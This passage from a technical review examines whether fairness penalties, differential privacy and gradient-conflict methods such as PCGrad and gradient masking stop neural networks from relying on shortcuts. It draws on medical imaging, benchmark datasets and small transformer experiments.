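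The averaging works because, under their assumptions, gender adds a fixed amount to the model's log odds. If a gender is 19 times as common among attorneys as among paralegals in training, it adds log 19 = 2.94, and the other gender subtracts the same amount. Averaging the predictions for the two gendered versions of each biography ranks candidates correctly but distorts their probabilities. Someone with a 90% chance of being an attorney, judging by the rest of their biography, gets 99% in one version and 32% in the other, which average to 66%. Matton and colleagues describe a correction that estimates how common each version would be in training. All of this requires knowing the shortcut and being able to edit it, but not a conflict between training objectives.

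These experiments don't establish Dai and Xiao's claim about text from other domains. Veitch and colleagues changed how often the label and the attribute agreed, but took all their test reviews from the same collection. Matton and colleagues did the same with biographies. Garg and colleagues measured differences between identity groups on comments from another internet forum, but measured overall AUC on Wikipedia comments. None of them tested whether independence from gender improves a sentiment classifier's F₁ score on a new kind of text.

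### Fairness at a new hospital

Medical researchers have tested penalties across hospitals. Concern about race grew after *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Judy Gichoya and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans, which clinical experts can't do. The networks could do this even with images from other hospitals and with blurry or noisy images, and neither body weight nor differences in disease rates explained the result. Developers therefore can't prevent a network from detecting race by cropping out part of the image. But a network that can recover an attribute doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis, as the rebalanced retinal scans show.

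Alexander Brown and colleagues designed a test for this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They trained networks to predict both a disease and the patient's age from shared features. They varied how strongly the networks encoded age by scaling the gradient from the age task, or reversing it as an adversary does. If networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair between age groups, the networks are probably using age as a shortcut to predict the disease. In some of their experiments with X-rays and skin images, the unfairness did not follow this pattern. The difference between age groups must then have another cause, so an adversary would be the wrong remedy.

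The most relevant evidence is in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024), which used six chest X-ray datasets from around the world, along with skin and eye images. Methods that correct for demographic shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data from the original source, often with little loss of accuracy. But the models with the smallest gaps there were not reliably the fairest on data from other sources. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer on the new data, which suggests that developers should check what a model encodes as well as how its errors differ between groups.

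This doesn't contradict Makar and D'Amour's proofs, which cover only a change in how strongly the attribute correlates with the label. A new hospital may also have different scanners or sicker patients, or label its images differently. Equal error rates at one hospital depend on all of these, and a penalty computed there can't correct for how they differ elsewhere.

### When age matters to the diagnosis

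A reasonable objection to these penalties is that a doctor would want to use some of the attributes. Heart failure is more common in older people nearly everywhere, so age can be a core feature for diagnosing it. But the link between age and heart failure may be much stronger in a particular dataset than in the hospitals where the model will be used, as in the skewed heart failure data of Jabbour and colleagues. The model should then use age, but give it less weight than it would learn from the training data.

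One solution is to separate the evidence in the image from the evidence in the patient's age. If age and the signs of disease in the image are unrelated among patients with the same diagnosis, their contributions to the log odds can be added, as in Matton and colleagues' formula for gender. A developer could penalise the image model for depending on age during training, then add the contribution of age for the hospital in question. Suppose the image alone suggests a 50% chance of heart failure, and the patient's age group is three times as common among local patients with heart failure as among those without it. Including age raises the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability to 75%. A hospital with a different age pattern could change the contribution of age without retraining the image model.

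The separation fails if age changes what the disease looks like. Makar and D'Amour give the example of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in which the same condition can look very different in a child and an adult. The model then needs the patient's age to classify the recording correctly, so removing age from its internal features could cause more mistakes.

Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant model must ignore any part of the input that the attribute affects, even if that part helps to determine the label and would improve predictions in every setting. For instance, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model that must be invariant to enthusiasm can't predict helpfulness from the detail that enthusiasm added.

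## Does training with differential privacy remove shortcuts?

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one person's record, whatever the record contains, so a developer can use it without suspecting a particular attribute of being a shortcut. It might therefore work against shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Dai and Xiao expect it to improve results at outside hospitals, but Ziller and colleagues did not test this.

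### How private training works

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and takes a step. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, describe the standard private version, called DP-SGD, which repeats five steps:

1. Draw a random batch from the training data.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example.
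3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖g‖). A gradient longer than C keeps its direction but shrinks to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise whose standard deviation is proportional to C.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the model.

Clipping limits how much one example can contribute to a step, and the noise hides the contribution that remains.

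The guarantee applies to the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of models that training could produce. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and δ is a small allowance, usually about one divided by the number of records. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's X-ray was in the training data. If we ignore δ, access to the model can raise that to at most 73% when ε is 1, and at most 99.97% when ε is 8. Each training step uses some of the budget, so a developer who wants a small ε has to add more noise or stop sooner.

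### One record or thousands

Training with differential privacy might help remove shortcuts because it makes individual records hard to memorise. In the earlier max-margin example, the shortcut survived because the model could memorise the exceptions. A model that can't easily memorise them might instead learn a feature that explains them too.

Training with differential privacy can limit overfitting. *LLM-CEG* (2026) fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a small language model, on 300 short sentences from patient records, then measured its perplexity on general text (lower means better predictions). Perplexity was 179.9 after ordinary training and between 119 and 122 after private training. The ordinary model had overfitted the 300 sentences and lost some of its general ability. Stopping ordinary training sooner might have helped as much.

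But a model can learn a shortcut without overfitting to any single record. Thousands of X-rays carry a hospital's mark, and removing any one of them barely changes what the model learns about the mark. A training procedure can therefore satisfy the differential privacy guarantee and still learn the shortcut every time.

The protection weakens quickly as more records carry the pattern. Changing k records one at a time applies the inequality k times, so e^ε becomes e^(kε). Suppose that 1% of training runs would link some pattern to the label even if no training image contained it. With ε = 1, and again ignoring δ, adding one image with the pattern can raise this to at most 2.7%, and adding three can raise it to at most 20%. With five images, the bound exceeds 100% and so sets no limit. With ε = 8, this happens with just one image.

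Privacy is therefore most likely to help with shortcuts that appear in only a few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, tested how few examples a network needs to learn a shortcut. They added a pattern, such as a small square or random noise, to a few training images of one class. They then added it to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a set amount. With the strongest noise pattern, altering three of at least 50,000 training images was enough for a significant effect on all three datasets. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so an internal test would not have revealed the problem.

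They found the same effect with natural photographs. They removed pictures of one setting, such as autumn, from the training data, then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine such trials, the network became significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for that kind of object.

Clipping alone did not reduce these rare shortcuts without also lowering test accuracy. This is probably because a clipped gradient still points the same way each time the network sees the image, so the small updates add up. The privacy guarantee requires noise as well as clipping. Yang and colleagues call differential privacy a provable way to prevent rare shortcuts but warn that it may greatly reduce accuracy. They tested gradient clipping and adding noise to the images, but not the full private algorithm. The calculation above suggests that the guarantee is useful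 only when ε is small and very few images contain the pattern.

### Clipping the exceptions

Clipping can make a model rely more on a common shortcut, because it mainly shrinks the gradients of the exceptions, the examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose that in a batch of 100, 95 examples agree with the shortcut and 5 are exceptions, and that the model is 99% confident in the shortcut's answer on each. Under cross-entropy, each example that agrees with the shortcut has a gradient of size 0.01, while each exception has a gradient of size 0.99 in the opposite direction.

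| Training | Push towards the shortcut | Push against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 | 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 | The shortcut weakens |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 | 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 | The shortcut strengthens |

If the clipping limit is below 0.19, the ordinary examples outweigh the ones where the shortcut fails. When the shortcut is the model's only feature, ordinary training stops strengthening it once the model is 95% confident, which matches how often the shortcut is right. With clipping at 0.1, training keeps strengthening the shortcut until the model is 99.5% confident.

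Clipping also slows the learning of the core feature. Both kinds of example push the model towards that feature, but most of the push comes from the exceptions. If the core feature accounts for the same share of every gradient, clipping at 0.1 reduces the total push towards it by about three-quarters. A developer could raise the limit to 1, which no gradient in this batch exceeds, but the same privacy guarantee would then require ten times as much noise.

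Group DRO and rebalancing give the exceptions more weight, which is harder to do under differential privacy. In the example, doubling the exceptions' weight after clipping would raise their total push to 1.00, just enough to outweigh the ordinary examples. But each exception could then contribute twice the limit that the privacy calculation depends on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that such methods can't be combined directly with DP-SGD for this reason.

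### Small groups and difficult diagnoses

In 2019, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that private training reduces accuracy most for groups with few training examples. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they kept only 500 of the 5,851 training images of the digit 8. A model trained in the ordinary way still classified 97% of the 8s correctly, compared with 99% of the 2s, which were not rare. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on the 8s to 93%, and so did noise alone. Using both, with a privacy budget of 6.23, reduced it to 77%, while accuracy on the 2s was 98%.

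A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. After clipping, their combined gradient was often too small to stand out from the noise. Larger batches narrowed the gap but used up more of the privacy budget, and longer training didn't close it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained classifiers to judge the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To make the task easier, they gave 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. The private models classified the standard American English tweets almost perfectly but did much worse on the African-American English ones. They had apparently failed to make full use of even an obvious clue when it appeared in only a few hundred tweets. Private training can therefore prevent a model from learning rare features, whether they are shortcuts or core features.

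*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024), a much larger medical study, found that a group's size mattered less than how hard its X-rays were to classify. The study used 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients at a hospital in Aachen, Germany. The researchers first trained a network on public X-rays, then continued training it with differential privacy on the Aachen images. Averaged over eight labels, the AUC was 0.897 without privacy, 0.874 with ε = 7.89 and 0.831 with ε = 0.29.

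The loss for each diagnosis was almost unrelated to its number of training examples (a correlation of 0.06). Diagnoses that were difficult without privacy tended to lose more. Patients under 30 supplied only 4,279 of the 153,502 training images, but under the strictest privacy budget their AUC fell by 0.052, compared with 0.069 for patients aged 80 or over. The researchers suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because they can cooperate better while the image is taken.

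This is reassuring about small groups, but less so about exceptions to a shortcut. A model that follows the shortcut gets the exceptions wrong, so they are difficult cases for it even when the images are clear. The study grouped patients by age and sex, not by whether a shortcut gave the right answer. Its privacy guarantee also covered single images, although patients had more than four each on average. A rare shortcut found in one patient, such as an unusual implant, could therefore appear in several images and get weaker protection.

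### Privacy on Waterbirds and CelebA

Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) ran the most direct test in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, using datasets with known shortcuts. They first attacked models trained without differential privacy, trying to tell which images had been in the training data, and found that the models had memorised exceptions to the shortcut far more than ordinary examples. On Waterbirds, at a false alarm rate of about 3%, the attack identified 30.9% of the training images in the most exposed group of exceptions. It identified 3.1% in a group where the shortcut worked, about what guessing would achieve.

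They then repeated the attack on models trained with group DRO and last-layer retraining. Both methods improved worst-group accuracy, but the attack still identified 31.1% and 33.2% of the exceptions. A model can therefore rely less on a shortcut without memorising less, which weakens the argument that memorisation has to be removed.

Zhang and colleagues trained models with differential privacy, using privacy budgets (ε) from 1 to 128 and batches of 1,024 images. On CelebA, they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Worst-group accuracy was lowest at ε = 1 and improved as they relaxed the privacy guarantee. If privacy removed the gender shortcut, a stricter guarantee should have raised worst-group accuracy over at least part of this range.

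On Waterbirds, relaxing the privacy guarantee did not bring the same improvement. Zhang and colleagues had to train this network from scratch, because ImageNet contains some of the same bird photographs and pretraining on them would have invalidated the guarantee. They attribute the result to this, saying that without good starting weights the network failed to learn features that generalise. The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, since the two experiments also used different data.

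Batch size matters because the algorithm adds noise once per batch. In the full Waterbirds training set, a random batch of 64 images contains, on average, less than one waterbird on land, while a batch of 1,024 contains about 12. The exceptions in a large batch can therefore stand out from the noise. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that large batches can reduce the gap between groups. But a larger batch also contains proportionally more ordinary examples, so it would not change which group outweighs the other in the clipping example.

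### Private models at other hospitals

In *Preserving privacy in domain transfer of medical AI models* (2023), Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether training with differential privacy helps networks at new hospitals. They used more than 590,000 chest X-rays in five collections from Vietnam, the United States, Germany and Spain. They trained networks on one collection at a time, with and without differential privacy, and tested them on the other four. The private networks had privacy budgets between 0.72 and 1.17. They had expected privacy to maintain accuracy at other hospitals, and perhaps improve it, because of its regularising effect.

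The table gives the AUC, averaged over four diagnoses and a label for healthy patients. The values in the last two columns are also averaged over the four networks trained elsewhere.

| Test collection | Trained there, no privacy | Trained elsewhere, no privacy | Trained elsewhere, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CheXpert (US) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
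| UKA-CXR (Germany) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Across 20 pairs of training and test collections, the private network scored higher than the ordinary one in 6, lower in 11 and the same in 3, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For one diagnosis, an enlarged heart, private training was significantly worse, at 0.81 compared with 0.83. Privacy at this level lowered scores only slightly at other hospitals, but it didn't bring the improvement that Dai and Xiao describe.

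Differential privacy may have removed patterns that were useful only at Aachen, whose images make up the UKA-CXR collection. Such patterns would be shortcuts by Geirhos and colleagues' definition. In the fairness study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, a privacy budget of about 1 lowered the AUC on new Aachen patients by 0.047. In the five-collection study, networks trained on Aachen images had an average AUC of about 0.765 on images from elsewhere, with or without privacy. The removal of shortcuts is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different sets of labels and neither measured reliance on a particular shortcut. Even if it's right, patients elsewhere gained nothing, because the gap between Aachen and other sites narrowed only through lower scores at Aachen.

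Adnan, Kalra and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning and differential privacy for medical image analysis*, tested differential privacy on tissue slides from two types of lung cancer. Four hospitals trained a shared model by *federated learning*, in which each hospital trains on its own images and sends only model updates to a central server. Accuracy on held-out slides from these hospitals was 82.3% both with differential privacy (ε = 2.90) and without it. On slides from three other hospitals, it was 70.7% with differential privacy and 74.1% without.

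That loss may be smaller than it looks, since the paper also reports 74.0% external accuracy for a private model with the same settings. The data offered only a weak hospital shortcut. Always guessing the more common cancer overall would be right for 56% of the slides from the four training hospitals, and guessing the more common cancer at each hospital would be right for 62%. Privacy therefore had little of the shortcut to remove, so the experiment is weaker evidence about data like those of Zech and colleagues, where knowing the hospital was nearly enough to predict the label.

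*FedUDG* (2026), which adds DP-SGD to a federated method designed for new settings, still describes generalisation under formal privacy as underexplored.

### Two theories of the added noise

Two recent papers analyse private training in small neural networks and seem to disagree. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which adding noise to each training step improves accuracy. Each input has two parts, a signal that determines the label and random noise unrelated to the label. If the signal is weak, ordinary gradient descent can bring the training loss close to zero by memorising the noise in each example, while its error rate on new examples stays at 11% or more. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent with added noise learns the signal and does well on new examples if training stops early enough.

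Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, find that privacy harms rare groups. In their model, most examples of a class share a common feature, and the rest have a rare one. One term in their upper bound on a group's test loss is proportional to

1/(γ · F · Λ),

where γ is the group's share of the training data, F is the size of its feature divided by the size of the privacy noise, and Λ is smaller for groups whose gradients need more clipping. If F and Λ are equal, this term is 50 times as large for a group that makes up 1% of the data as for one that makes up half. Their lower bound on the expected loss also contains a term that grows as the group gets smaller.

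Xu and Chen reconcile the two results by noting that Shi and colleagues study inputs with a very large number of dimensions, while their own analysis covers moderate numbers. Shi and colleagues also use a different algorithm, which adds noise without clipping, so the exceptions in the clipping example would keep their full influence.

Neither model contains a shortcut. The noise that Shi and colleagues' networks memorise has no relation to the label, so not memorising it prevents overfitting but wouldn't stop a network from learning a hospital's mark. In Xu and Chen's model, the rare feature always indicates the right class, and the common feature is absent from those examples. An exception to a shortcut is harder to learn, because the common feature is present and indicates the wrong label.

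Xu and Chen also prove that public pretraining helps less as the features in the public data differ more from those in the private data. Pretraining may therefore be less useful for unusual images than it was for the faces in CelebA. It can also introduce shortcuts, as in the pathology models that encoded which hospital an image came from. The privacy guarantee does not limit what a network learned from public data.

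## Does conflict between training gradients remove shortcuts?

Clipping and noise treat each example's gradient separately. Other methods compare the gradients of two objectives and change the training step when they conflict. Some of these methods keep the conflict and others remove it, so they are directly relevant to Dai and Xiao's argument that conflict works as regularisation.

### Averaging, projection and masking

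Training on a sum of losses averages their gradients, up to a constant factor. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced an alternative called PCGrad. When two gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative inner product, it replaces g₁ with its projection

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²)·g₂,

which removes the part of g₁ that points against g₂. It changes g₂ in the same way and then adds the two results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

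*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) proposed masking, which averages the gradients, then sets the average to zero for every parameter on which their signs disagree.

Suppose a model has one weight for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each objective's gradient descent step is a pair (core, shortcut), where a positive number increases the weight. These steps are the gradients with their signs reversed, which doesn't affect the three rules. One objective's step is (1, 3) and the other's is (1, −2). Their inner product is 1 − 6 = −5, so the objectives conflict.

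1. Averaging gives (1, 0.5).
2. For projection, the squared lengths are 10 and 5. The first step becomes (1, 3) + (5/5)·(1, −2) = (2, 1), and the second becomes (1, −2) + (5/10)·(1, 3) = (1.5, −0.5). Their average is (1.75, 0.25).
3. Masking keeps the core component, where both signs are positive, and drops the other, which gives (1, 0).

Only masking stops the push towards the shortcut, although projection halves it. The outcome is different for the two conflicting objectives discussed earlier in connection with Dai and Xiao's argument. Their steps, with the core feature listed first, are (1, 1) and (−3, 1), so both push towards the shortcut but they push in opposite directions on the core feature.

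| Rule | Objectives agree on the core feature | Objectives agree on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 1) |
| Projection, then averaging | (1.75, 0.25) | (−0.8, 1.6) |
| Masking | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

In the second case, projection strengthens the push towards the shortcut by 60%, and masking leaves only that push. Both rules favour whatever the objectives agree on, so they help only if the objectives agree on the core feature and disagree on the shortcut.

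Masking also depends on how the network stores its features. Suppose raising one parameter strengthens both features, while raising a second strengthens the core feature and weakens the shortcut. The objectives in the first case would then give steps of 4 and −1 for the first parameter, and −2 and 3 for the second. The signs differ for both parameters, so masking would stop the model from learning anything. Projection gives the same combined step for any choice of perpendicular axes.

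### What PCGrad was designed to do

Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad to remove conflict between gradients, although *Embracing Contradiction* presents it as an algorithm that makes use of conflict. They consider conflict harmless on its own but harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and harms the other more than expected.

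"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" proves that, for two convex losses, PCGrad ends either at the lowest value of the summed loss or at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. PCGrad is therefore a way of minimising the same sum. If a shortcut gives the lowest sum, as colour does on Coloured MNIST, PCGrad does not steer training away from it.

Dai and Xiao support their argument with results on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. Networks trained on it learn to label objects and estimate both depth and the direction each surface faces. They report that PCGrad raised the mean overlap between predicted and true object regions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the root-mean-square error in depth by 0.04 metres.

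In the main comparison by Yu and colleagues, adding PCGrad to the same architecture with the same task weights raised the overlap from 17.67% to 20.17%, or 2.5 points, so the gain Dai and Xiao quote is roughly right. The comparison doesn't support their figure for depth error. The mean absolute error fell from 0.5927 to 0.5904, a reduction of 0.0023, which is about a seventeenth of the one they quote, and the comparison doesn't include a root-mean-square error.

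Neither figure measures reliance on a shortcut. The paper does contain some evidence of regularisation. On NYUv2, training losses fell about as fast with PCGrad as without it, but the loss on held-out images ended lower with PCGrad for two of the three tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that PCGrad leads the tasks to share more features, so the labels for one task regularise the others. This supports the idea that several objectives can regularise a model, but the improvement came from removing conflict from the updates, and Dai and Xiao's mechanism requires that conflict.

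Yu and colleagues also trained a network to predict all 40 attributes of the celebrity photographs in CelebA, and its average error was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for an earlier multi-task method. The attributes include gender and hair colour, the shortcut and the label in the earlier group experiments, but an average over all 40 can't show whether the network used gender to predict hair colour. Training it to predict gender also rewards the network for encoding the shortcut.

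Later work casts doubt on whether such methods improve even ordinary accuracy. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that minimising the plain sum of the losses, with standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training, matched or beat them in common supervised and reinforcement learning settings. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found, in large experiments on language and vision tasks, no improvement beyond what a weighted average of the losses could achieve.

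*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival to PCGrad, suggests that removing the conflicting part of each gradient may not always be right. The reason given is that PCGrad makes its projections in random order when there are more than two tasks, and this randomness matters a great deal in practice.

Kurin and colleagues suggest that many of the specialised methods work partly as regularisers, which would explain why ordinary regularisation can replace them. If so, the specialised methods have the same limits as regularisation, which lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when Sagawa and colleagues used it without group DRO.

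### Masking shortcuts that differ between environments

Parascandolo and colleagues designed masking to discourage shortcuts. They describe two books of chess puzzles, one with red arrows printed over the solutions and the other with handwritten notes. A student could solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one book and the notes in the other, without learning chess. Averaging the gradients from the two books allows this because it keeps any pattern that helps with either book. Masking is meant to keep only patterns that help with both.

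With d environments, the method keeps the gradient component for parameter j if

|Σ_e sign(∇L_e)ⱼ| ≥ τ·d,

where L_e is the loss in environment e and the threshold τ is between 0 and 1. At τ = 0 this is ordinary averaging, and at τ = 1 all environments must agree. With ten environments and τ = 0.8, at least nine must agree.

They tested this on artificial data with two classes. The core feature was a pair of interlocking spirals, which were the same in every environment but hard to learn. The shortcut was a set of simple clusters in other dimensions. Within each environment, a straight line could separate the classes by the shortcut, but the line's direction differed between environments. A new straight line perfectly separated the pooled training data from all environments. In the test data, the shortcut was random.

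Masking was the only method that reached perfect test accuracy. The other methods included standard regularisers, invariant risk minimisation and an adversary trained to identify the environment. The adversary failed because the network could make the environments indistinguishable while using only the shortcut.

Parascandolo and colleagues also measured where the training signal came from. They shuffled the shortcut among the examples to isolate the gradient due to the core feature, then shuffled the core feature to isolate the gradient due to the shortcut. In an untrained network, the ordinary average gradient had a correlation of about 0.4 with the core signal, but the shortcut's signal was stronger. As they raised the threshold, the shortcut's share shrank until most of what remained came from the core feature. When they instead kept only the components on which the environments disagreed,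 the correlation with the core signal fell sharply. In these data, the conflicting part of the gradient came mostly from the shortcut, so conflict helped to locate the shortcut, but training on that part would have reinforced it.

The method can also work without recorded environments. A test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, treated each image in a batch of 80 as its own environment. With random labels, a standard network memorised the training set, but masking with a slightly raised threshold prevented this. With the true labels, both networks learned and did well on new images. When a quarter of the labels were random, the masked network tended to predict the true class of the mislabelled images. Masking can therefore limit memorisation, but a hospital's mark that appears in thousands of images would produce gradients that agree, and masking keeps those.

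Coloured MNIST shows the same limit when the environments are known. Colour predicts the label in both training environments, so at first the gradients from both increase the weight on colour. In a model with one weight for colour and one for the digit, these gradients begin to conflict when the colour weight reaches about 1.39, the best value for the environment where colour is less reliable. Masking would then keep the weight at about 1.39, while averaging would raise it to about 1.73. But the best weight for the digit is only 1.10, so the model would still follow colour whenever colour and digit indicate different labels.

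Parascandolo and colleagues say their algorithm is unlikely to be practical for every application. *SAND-mask* (2021) lists the algorithm's failure modes and then proposes a modified version.

### Adding a second task

A second task might reduce a shortcut, even without special treatment of the gradients, if it requires features the model would not learn from the first task alone. But it can also introduce a new shortcut. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) studies two tasks whose labels are correlated in the training data but each have their own core feature, and finds that multi-task models can pick up more spurious correlations than models trained on one task.

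For example, suppose a network learns to detect both pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, and the two labels agree for 90% of the training patients. The signs of pneumonia identify pneumonia correctly 85% of the time, and the signs of fluid identify fluid correctly 95% of the time. The signs of fluid therefore match the pneumonia label in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of cases, slightly more often than the signs of pneumonia. At a hospital where the two conditions are unrelated, they would match it only 50% of the time. A network trained on pneumonia alone could also learn this shortcut, but training on the second task builds the feature into the shared layers, where it is easy to use. Because the feature improves training performance on both tasks, they don't conflict over it, and neither projection nor masking would remove it.

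*Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (2023) reports more favourable results for networks that were already pretrained. Adding a second task during fine-tuning sometimes gave better worst-group accuracy than standard training or Just Train Twice. After experiments on artificial data, the paper recommends combining a suitable second task with regularisation, which does not involve conflict between the tasks.

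Two other studies changed the training task. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), Joshua Robinson and colleagues studied contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to pick out two altered copies of the same image from among other images. A network can often do this with a few easy features and ignore the rest. Making the images harder to tell apart improved some features but suppressed others, much as removing one shortcut from UrbanCars strengthened the other. Robinson and colleagues instead modified the features during training so that the network could not keep relying on the same ones. This reduced the suppression and improved results on ordinary photographs and on images of lung disease.

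In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022), Anil Palepu and Andrew Beam trained networks on chest X-rays together with text. These networks relied less on visual shortcuts than networks trained only on labels, and lost the shortcuts faster during later fine-tuning. A likely reason is that radiologists' reports describe the patient's lungs and seldom mention marks on the film. Palepu and Beam say the method provides some resilience but not a complete solution. In both studies, the new task made other features useful for training without having to conflict with accuracy.

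### When unbalanced data help

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) tracked gradient conflict through the training of small transformers to see whether it preceded the loss of a shortcut, which none of the experiments above did. Each input was a list of five whole numbers between 0 and 19, and the network had to predict whether their sum was odd or even. The shortcut was to look only at whether the largest number was odd or even.

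The training set contained 16,384 lists, and the shortcut gave the right answer for 50%, 70% or 90% of them. The test set contained 2,048 lists for which the shortcut always gave the wrong answer. Chou and Hoang trained each network 30 times from different random starting points, for 15,000 passes through the data. They tested it every 100 passes and counted a run as generalising if the network classified every test list correctly at least once.

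They also computed one gradient from ordinary examples, where the shortcut was right, and another from exceptions, where it was wrong. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is −1 when they point in opposite directions, 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. The gradient ratio is the length of the exceptions' average gradient divided by that of the ordinary examples. The table gives averages at the end of training. An attention head is a unit within a layer that determines how much each number in the list contributes to the next step.

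| Network | Shortcut right in training | Runs that generalised | Cosine similarity | Gradient ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 50% | 10 of 30 | −0.46 | 1.0 |
| One layer, one head | 70% | 2 of 30 | −0.95 | 2.4 |
| One layer, one head | 90% | 0 of 30 | −0.98 | 8.8 |
| Two layers, two heads | 50% | 0 of 30 | 0.12 | 1.0 |
| Two layers, two heads | 70% | 13 of 30 | −0.50 | 2.6 |
| Two layers, two heads | 90% | 23 of 30 | −0.08 | 16.8 |

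When the shortcut was more reliable in training, the larger networks generalised more often and the smaller ones less often. At 50% reliability, however, the largest number carries no information about the answer, so the training data contain no shortcut. The two-layer networks failed there because they didn't learn to add up the numbers, not because they relied on the largest one. On the test lists, they gave it only about 11% of their attention.

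The two gradients conflicted in every configuration. At some point in training they were almost exactly opposed, with an average minimum cosine similarity of −0.98 or lower in all six rows. The one-layer networks at 90% had the strongest conflict, and it lasted throughout training, but they all kept the shortcut. If conflict forced a model to abandon its shortcut, these networks should have been the first to do so.

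The gradient ratios explain how a network can stay there. Training on the average loss stops changing a model when the total gradient from the ordinary examples cancels the total from the exceptions. With 90% ordinary examples, each exception's gradient must therefore be nine times as large as an ordinary example's. With 70% the ratio is 7/3, or 2.3, and with equal numbers it is 1. The one-layer networks ended close to these ratios, with nearly opposite gradients at 70% and 90%, so training had stopped changing them while they still used the shortcut.

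The two-layer networks that generalised at 90% first classified nearly all the ordinary examples correctly and nearly all the exceptions incorrectly. Accuracy on the exceptions rose later, after a few hundred to more than 10,000 passes, while accuracy on the ordinary examples stayed high.

Chou and Hoang attribute this to *shortcut saturation*. Once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers on the ordinary examples, the gradients from those examples almost vanish, while each exception still produces a large one. A second layer may let the network learn the sum in response, while a single layer has to use the same parameters for both rules. The same vanishing gradients cause gradient starvation, but the network can still learn the core feature if exceptions are common enough, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations.

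But saturation doesn't explain why a smaller share of exceptions should help. In the max-margin example earlier, adding exceptions weakened the shortcut, whereas here the number of successful runs rose from 13 to 23 as the share of exceptions fell from 30% to 10%. This may be because the linear model already had the core feature as an input and only had to give it enough weight, while the transformers had to construct a rule that combines five numbers.

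### Does the end of conflict matter?

In most configurations, the runs that generalised ended with less conflict than those that didn't. For the two-layer, two-head networks at 90%, the average cosine similarity was 0.10 in the successful runs and −0.65 in the rest. This difference doesn't by itself show that resolving the conflict removed the shortcut.

The same networks at 50% are evidence against this, because the conflict ended in 28 of their 30 runs, yet none generalised. Generalisation could also be what ends the conflict, since a network that has learned to add up the numbers fits both kinds of example, and their gradients then need not oppose each other. Chou and Hoang conclude that the end of conflict accompanies generalisation but does not produce it by itself.

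Chou and Hoang also measured the heads' attention and found that networks that stayed on the shortcut kept attending mainly to the largest number. At 90%, the one-layer, one-head networks put 99% of their attention on it, averaged over all runs. The two-layer, two-head networks put 22% on it in the runs that generalised and 62% in those that didn't. These measurements used a single example list, and they are correlational because Chou and Hoang did not test whether forcing the heads to attend less to the largest number makes the network generalise.

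With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head runs at 90% classified every test list correctly at some point, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly the shortcut's accuracy. To know when to stop training, a developer would need test examples that contradict the shortcut, and those are hard to collect if nobody has noticed the shortcut.

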